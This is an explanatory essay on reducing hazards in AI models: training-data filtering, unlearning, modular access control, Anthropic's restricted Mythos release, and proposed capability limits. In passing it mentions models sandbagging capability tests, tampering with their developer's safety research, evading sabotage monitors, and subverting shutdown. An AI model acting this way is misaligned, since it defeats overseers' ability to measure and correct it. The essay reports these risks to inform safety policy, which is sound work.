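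A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Before pretraining, the developer can delete the documents about a dangerous subject from the collection.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to reduce the hazard by filtering the training data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strict version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the final phase and cleared about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

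The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On questions about biological threats, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when the testers scored each possible answer separately. Filtering did not measurably lower their performance on unrelated subjects.

The experimenters also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on chosen text. The filtered models still substantially resisted this after up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier protections, applied after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

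Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so they describe the loss of 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing as a 33% reduction. Two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Choosing which documents to remove was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial examples slightly raised the score on the harmful knowledge test when they added it as a second check on real documents.

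Filtering whole documents misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The models with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones, although some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject would not know what to refuse.

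The figure of 7,000 measures how much training the model has in effect lost. Nobody knows how many attacks that loss would prevent, so the figure can't be read as a risk reduction factor.

### Why later removal is less durable

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One method trains the model to scramble its internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. This seems to block access to the knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training can restore access. O'Brien and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid one such method, circuit breaking, but did not restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

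Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared several methods on models with about a billion parameters, again using medicine as the stand-in. Their own method filtered the documents and then, every 50 steps of ordinary training, added one step that made the model worse at predicting the deleted text. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

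| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

Unlearning added little, while suppression during training added a lot. But even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because a model can relearn the style of medical papers much faster than it can learn particular facts. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one when the attack ended.

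Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the text is the real obstacle, since the biology dataset they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, the protection depends on how hard the missing documents are to find, and a developer who removes a paper from the training data gains little protection against a determined attacker if that paper is free online.

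An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models used it to answer correctly. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking work well together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search for themselves. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can plan a long project around what it finds.

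Outsiders also find it hard to know how much filtering companies do. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. An assessor who credits only proven protection would need more evidence of the filtering.

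### Knowledge in a removable module

A developer may want to keep dangerous knowledge available to some customers, but training a separate filtered model for every group would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model with small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module and only sometimes updated the rest of the model. Switching off a module then left a model much like one never trained on that text.

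One training run with four modules replaced five separate runs. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues have not tested frontier models. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. When half the training text had no label, a model with its modules switched off predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method that confines knowledge of biology to part of a model trained on Wikipedia.

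Whether a module reduces the hazard depends on where it is kept. If the developer deletes the virology module before publishing the weights, nobody who downloads them gets it. If the developer keeps the whole model on its servers and switches the module on only for approved users, a thief who copies the whole model still gets the module.

### Narrow and non-agentic systems

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training has not reliably produced models that resist toxic prompts. They suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a tendency can emerge from almost any text. Filtering out virology would therefore not stop a model from overstepping the limits of its task. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, removing papers from training data if they describe how an AI could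 deceive or sabotage.

A more radical proposal is to avoid building agents, which are systems that plan, act and pursue goals by themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls instead for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help researchers. This would be substitution in Kletz's sense, and it would address a hazard that filtering does not address.

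The 2025 paper sets out a design that has yet to be developed, so it lacks the kind of test results that filtering has. Customers could also no longer hand over a whole task, which is much of what companies now sell. Somebody could undo the substitution by writing a program that queries the system for the next action and carries it out. Even a system that never acts could still tell a person how to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for ordinary agents, which would make it one more safeguard.

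Narrow models, by contrast, are already widely used. A protein language model is trained on sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and biologists use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. It can't write a phishing email or break into a server, but it could help somebody design a more dangerous virus. A narrow model can therefore lack most of a general model's hazards and still have a serious one in its own field.

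Filtering works on these models too, but it is cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the ability for less than $80 even in the largest model. The researchers conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the dangerous data.

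### Smaller models and shorter training

The crudest way to reduce the hazard is to build a less capable model. In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues measured how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose by about 0.20 for viral proteins and 0.23 for other proteins between the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest. A developer who chose the smallest model for safety would give up both gains, whereas filtering the largest model lowered its score by about 0.12 on viral proteins and barely changed it on the others.

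A small model does have the advantage that nobody can give it the abilities it lacks by supplying a few missing documents. An attacker would have to train a bigger model, which costs far more than $80, unless somebody else has already published one.

A developer could also train a large model until tests show that it has reached a chosen capability, and then stop. OpenAI's halt clause describes such a stop at the Critical level, and the company's leaders have proposed capability limits for the whole industry. The developer loses everything the model would have learned afterwards, including harmless abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can resume the training, and better tools may let a finished model do more without further training. The tests must also detect the capability in time, and a model could defeat them by deliberately underperforming.

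### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can limit a model's reach without changing the model. They can take away tools, cut it off from the live internet, or let only some people use it, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. Cutting off the internet makes the model less useful for research and much ordinary office work. It also works only if the isolation holds, and the isolation failed in OpenAI's September training run. But cutting off the internet fits well with filtering, because a model that lacks a dangerous fact and can't search for it has to work it out.

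Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and wrote in its report on the model that the large increase in capabilities had led it to decide against general release. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Via Satellite's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's report, says that classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block their requests.

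Restricting access to Claude Mythos almost certainly made an attack less likely. A criminal could no longer open an account and ask for help, and would have to deceive Anthropic, break into a partner's account or steal the weights. The restriction also gave defenders time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. He expected similar abilities to spread before long. Flaws that partners repair in the meantime stay repaired, so a delay can reduce successful attacks even after it ends.

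But the hazard stayed in the weights, just as fencing off the pressure vessel doesn't change the gas inside. A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would be as capable as the original, so RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is not currently possible is more worrying for a model like this than for a filtered one.

In a separate risk report, Anthropic said that it also used Mythos Preview heavily within the company for coding, data generation and other work in which the model acts as an agent. The report considers whether a model with that much access could tamper with the company's systems or its safety research. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals of its own, but if it had, restricting public access would not have reduced this risk.

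A company can also undo a restriction simply by deciding to. WaveSpeedAI, a technology company, quotes Anthropic as saying that its "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class safely at scale. According to mythos.one's outside guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic was selling one model under two names by September. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, refuses risky requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another model, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on their requests. Within six months, Anthropic had moved from withholding a model from the public to relying on safeguards again.

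### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

Most of the cyclohexane at Flixborough was not used up in the reaction. Critics of hazard reduction can reply that a general-purpose model has no such surplus. Its dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for, so the developer is more like a company that makes chlorine and can't switch to a less poisonous chemical.

Cyber defence is the hardest case for removing the hazard, because defenders have to find flaws and write exploits just as attackers do. Via Satellite describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and links its importance for security to its level of coding ability. Even if a developer deleted every article about hacking from the training data, a model that understands code well enough to repair it might still work out how to break it. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity in a module, but they used academic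 papers and measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could still find flaws. To remove that ability reliably, a developer might have to make the model a worse programmer, and few customers would want such a model.

Specialised biology is easier to leave out of a model's training, because most people never need to know how to make a virus spread better and those facts are in relatively few documents. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families of viruses from a protein model's training mainly affected its predictions for those families, so a developer could target the most dangerous ones.

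Even here the separation is imperfect. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that harmful and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so removing one may damage the other. Glarou and Jaggi's results partly support this. Their suppressed model with about a billion parameters got worse at biology as well as medicine, though the drop in biology was only about a seventh as large. Vaccine researchers would be among those who lost most. A model can also regain removed knowledge by training on neighbouring subjects. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on mutations in non-viral proteins, it recovered 63% of the performance it had lost on viral ones.

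*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data and marking them, so that the model learns which questions to refuse. This keeps the knowledge available for legitimate science, but it adds a safeguard rather than reducing the hazard, and someone who stole the model could try to train the refusals away.

Filtering also faces a political objection. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government could use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions, and could influence other companies' models by altering public data. This is a good reason to publish a general description of what a filter removes, even if the list of deleted documents has to stay secret.

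### What partial removal could achieve

The dual-use objection is strong against complete removal, but a developer may need only partial removal. In the earlier example of a model that would lead to one attack every ten years, the developer needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000 and has evidence for a factor of 50.

Suppose that filtering makes the model useless to 19 out of 20 would-be attackers, and that restricting access to the remaining sensitive functions keeps out nine-tenths of the rest. (Both figures are invented.) The number of attacks that the safeguards must handle falls by a factor of 20 × 10, or 200, and the existing factor of 50 is then just enough. Together, the two changes reduce the required protection to a level the developer can demonstrate, although neither removes the hazard completely.

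Stolen weights would change this calculation, because a thief bypasses both the access rules and the safeguards, leaving filtering as the only protection. If attackers had a stolen copy 1% of the time, stolen copies alone would lead to an attack about once in 20,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 / 20 a year), five times the extended HSE limit. Without filtering, the rate would be once in 1,000 years.

This is the best argument for removing whatever dangerous knowledge can be removed, even from a model that stays on the company's servers. But anyone able to steal a frontier model's weights could probably afford to fine-tune them, so the factor of 20 might not hold against the attackers who matter most. The filtering experiments measured models' knowledge and how much training it takes to restore it, but not how many attackers would give up. For specialised biology, a developer could at least try to estimate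 that number from how hard the missing data are to obtain. For cyberattacks, where the ability comes with being good at programming, most of the required risk reduction would still have to come from access limits, safeguards and faster repair of software flaws.

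## Should AI development have an upper limit on capability?

A developer that can neither remove a dangerous ability from a model nor prove that its safeguards work can still decide not to build the model. A law could forbid a level of capability, or an industry standard could set a limit and raise it as the evidence on safety improves. A company could halt until it has specified safeguards, as OpenAI promised to do at its Critical capability level. It could also set no limit and judge each model individually, which has roughly been Anthropic's position since it dropped its general duty to pause. Biologists have recently debated a similar question about an organism that nobody has made.

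### Mirror life and biosafety level 4

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels, which end at 4. Level 4 staff work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory filters its exhaust air and sterilises its waste. Level 4 has no upper boundary, since it covers every organism too dangerous for level 3. In effect, people who use the scale assume that level 4 precautions are enough for any organism a scientist might want to study.

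In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists described mirror bacteria, which they thought no containment would be enough for. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

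Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants.

Adamala and colleagues considered making a mirror bacterium dependent on a nutrient that only a laboratory could supply. They thought this safeguard could fail through human error or evolution, or because someone deliberately removed it. Drugs might save some patients but could not protect whole ecosystems. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away.

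Sceptics replied that much of this was inference, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. It might starve in the wild, where much of the food has the wrong handedness for it, or immune systems might cope with it better than expected. Other scientists worried that restrictions would hinder research on mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues did not want to restrict these molecules.

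This left the steps between a molecule and a cell in dispute, especially the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, so a mirror version would be valuable for drug research but would also bring a mirror cell much closer. At meetings in 2025, scientists debated where to stop. That same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that the international community still had no plan for the risk.

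A prohibition suits mirror bacteria unusually well. Chemists can define them exactly, no company depends on selling them, and researchers can test mirror molecules on immune cells without building the organism. Advanced AI has no property like molecular handedness that separates a dangerous model from a safe one. A model just above a capability limit does the same things as one just below it, only somewhat better, and customers will probably pay more for it.

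### Prohibiting superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Like the mirror-life proposal, the statement would forbid something until the evidence changes, but it does not say who would judge whether scientists agree.

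Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* adds that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

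Descriptions of the bill's definition of superintelligence differ. In the sponsors' announcement, a superintelligence *exceeds* human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that covers systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second version might cover models already on sale. To comply, a company would need to know which tasks count, how many make a broad range, and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

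The bill has little chance in the current Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that month that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### Limits that would move

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a movable limit on AI capability in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants developers to agree not to exceed a set level until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

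Pachocki worries mainly about AI that improves the way developers train AI. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when one model suddenly began to solve many of them. He thinks a similar jump could happen in research on training methods as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The test at the first should be whether people can still monitor the models.

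Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, some limit would be needed even if every safeguard worked. The usual reason for a limit, and the one behind capability tiers, is that a model might help a criminal or misbehave, which better safeguards or better alignment would address. In a post on the same day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman said society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

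This is a large change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The new proposal doesn't explain why a limit would now be easier to enforce. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, points out that the proposal leaves open both enforcement and the role of governments.

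Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), hours earlier. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but sets out five principles for legislation, two of which would restrict capability directly. One is a waiting period before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one. The other would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed testers would carry out mandatory tests.

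Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model helps build its successor, a 90-day wait allows about four rounds of improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six, even if the other work takes no time. The wait limits the number of rounds but not how much a model improves in each. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

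Anthropic has begun with its own shorter wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 rounds a year. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that safety and security research is exempt, and that Amodei describes the company's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-life article (2024) | Creating mirror bacteria | Governments and research funders | Compelling evidence that the danger is not extraordinary |
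| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development for now | A new federal department | Nothing for superintelligence, new safety rules for the rest |
| Pachocki (2026) | Models beyond an agreed level | Developers, through a shared standard | A stated advance in monitoring |
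| Altman and Brockman (2026) | Progress past each threshold | Society, through standards not yet written | Demonstrated safeguards, and more capable people |
| Amodei (2026) | Training or using models whose safety lags behind their abilities | Agencies or licensed testers do the testing | Matching gains in safety and security |
| OpenAI's halt clause (2025) | Development at Critical | OpenAI | Specified safeguards |
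| Case-by-case judgement | Nothing in advance | Each developer | No limit to lift |

Most of the rows with the clearest prohibitions include no way to recognise when somebody has reached the limit. OpenAI has at least proposed a way to measure where a limit lies.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a text continues "valve opened", and the model gave "valve" a probability of 0.5 and then "opened" a probability of 0.125. Its losses on the two tokens are −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and −ln 0.125, or about 2.08. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens.

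For a text of *n* tokens, to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general formula is

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower score means better predictions. Pachocki gives scores for several OpenAI models on text that the company kept out of their training data. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to the following typical probabilities for the correct token. (The typical probability is a geometric mean.)

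| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% |

The model that produces new mathematics is therefore only ten percentage points better at guessing the next token than the model behind the first ChatGPT. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He doesn't know what will appear near 0.70 either, and warns that developers may not be testing for it.

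Perplexity is a useful measure because developers can watch it fall during training and stop at a chosen value, whereas they often discover a dangerous skill only after testing the finished model. A limit on perplexity would also still constrain a developer who stayed under a limit on computing power by finding a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

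The score is an average per token, and laboratories split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 80 longer ones, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, the first would look like a recent frontier model and the second like GPT-3.5.

Dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes solves this part of the problem. If the passage is 400 bytes long, both models score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested such a measure, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But the models must also predict the same text, because some kinds, such as computer code, are often easier to predict than conversation. A developer that trained on text similar to the test would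 score better without having built a generally better model.

OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Publishing the test text would make it useless as soon as a competitor trained on it. Microsoft has shown one way around this by running its MAI-2 Base model on the text with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokens. An independent organisation could do the same for the whole industry by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every developer's models on it. It would also need some assurance that the developers had submitted their best models.

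A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and would combine perplexity with other measurements, but the comparison would then depend again on the kinds of tests that perplexity was supposed to improve on.

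No one knows the lowest score a model could reach, either. Every text is partly unpredictable, so perfect prediction is impossible. If the lowest possible log-perplexity is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of the remaining 0.16, or more than a third. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, the same step removes only about an eighth. Two steps of equal size on OpenAI's scale could therefore differ greatly in importance, and Pachocki expects small gains to matter more as models approach the lowest possible score.

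The score is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If a developer removed every document on virology from the training data, the model's score on OpenAI's internal code would hardly change, but the model might become much less dangerous in biology. Nor does the score measure how far AI is ahead of people, which Altman and Brockman want to limit. People are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models from several years ago, so by this measure AI surpassed them long before it could do most of their work.

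Perplexity seems useful for showing that a developer has made a large advance in pretraining and should stop to examine what it has built, but on its own it is a poor basis for deciding that a model is too dangerous to exist. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

### The cost of a limit in the wrong place

A limit on capability would also limit what AI can do for medicine and science. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

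As a rough comparison, suppose that more capable AI would prevent 1% of the approximately 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then lead to 600,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than 600,000 / 8 billion, or about one in 13,000. If AI would prevent 20% of deaths, the delay would have to reduce the probability by more than about one in 670.

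Someone who thinks extinction is a realistic danger, and that researchers would make good use of the time, will find both figures easy to reach. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Someone who considers the danger negligible will think a limit causes deaths for almost no benefit. The calculation also supports a temporary limit better than a permanent one. Each further year of delay causes about as many deaths as the last, but it is unlikely to reduce the risk as much once researchers have solved the problems that extra time helps them solve.

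Nobody has good evidence for a particular limit. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risks. He would rather companies try imperfect commitments and revise them often, as they do with their products.

The best reply is that a limit set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. Developers who lose time under a low limit can raise it, but if the limit is too high, there might be nobody left to lower it. Karnofsky's method works well for problems that show up in time to fix them, but the mirror-life scientists could not recommend releasing a few bacteria to test the danger. It seems better to set the limit somewhat too low, provided that somebody has the authority and a reason to raise it.

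### Competitors who do not stop

The most common objection to any limit is that a company or country that stops will be overtaken by one that doesn't. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. A company that waited 90 days by itself could therefore lose most of its lead over its American rivals. The wait would slightly delay the careful company's model, but a less careful company would still release an equally capable one.

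This is a strong argument against acting alone but a weak one against a shared rule, because if every American laboratory has to wait 90 days, none gains on the others. OpenAI gives this reason for wanting common standards. It says that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies met comparable standards.

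Companies may not be able to agree on such a rule themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel, even if their motives are good. Critics similarly complain that under legislation, large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow.

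An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they kept going while American developers lost 90 days on each of three models in a year, the American developers would lose about nine months, possibly their whole lead. This is the worst case, because the wait Amodei proposes would stop only one use of each new model, and a company could still sell it, test it and do safety research with it. To protect the lead, Amodei would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop remote access from China to data centres, and improve security against model theft. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he says this combination would give America "the best of both worlds".

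The export controls might work for a while, but they could make it harder to agree on a limit with China later. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A government that sees a safety limit as a way to keep it behind has little reason to accept the limit. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same tension because it would both pursue international agreements and use export controls.

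In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. This is a good question for anyone who cites competition as a reason not to pause. If they answer yes, the disagreement is about the practical problem of verifying and enforcing an agreement. If they answer no, competition is not their real reason, and their case has to rest on the benefits of AI or on confidence that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full pause, and complains that Amodei does not explain his confidence.

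### Moving the limit under pressure

If a capability limit can be raised when the evidence improves, it can also be raised because a company needs a new product. Altman and Brockman would let their limits evolve "as confidence in safety, security, and alignment techniques increases", and they accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. But a company can easily become confident when a rival is about to release something better. Anthropic has already replaced its strictest promise with a weaker one, and OpenAI wrote its safeguards for Critical cyber capabilities after it had a Critical model.

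Supporters of a fixed prohibition could say they want to prevent exactly this. But a legislature can repeal a ban, and one that takes no account of evidence may lose support as models below the limit prove useful. A movable limit with demanding conditions might last longer, because developers who dislike it can try to meet the conditions for moving it.

Much depends on how precise the conditions for crossing the limit are. A developer could easily claim "better monitoring". A more precise condition could require it to show beforehand that its monitors catch, for example, 99 out of 100 sabotage attempts by a model trying to avoid detection. The test attempts would need to resemble real ones, but this condition would be harder to relax without anyone noticing. Whoever sets the condition should also specify what happens if nobody meets it, so that the passage of time does not become an argument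 for going ahead.

Who applies a limit matters as much as how it is worded. Amodei's proposal is stronger than OpenAI's on this point, because outsiders would test models and someone would have the power to block them. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. He would judge the company by whether it supports a strong bill based on Amodei's essay.

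An outside regulator could also fail. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, considers the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei says nothing about how to keep officials aligned with the public. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval.

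Their criticism applies even more strongly to case-by-case judgement by companies, because a company that can't measure the danger also has an interest in finding none. It applies less to an agreed limit that a developer can cross only after showing that its model is safe enough. Poor tests then favour waiting, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better ones, whereas they favour release if a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it.
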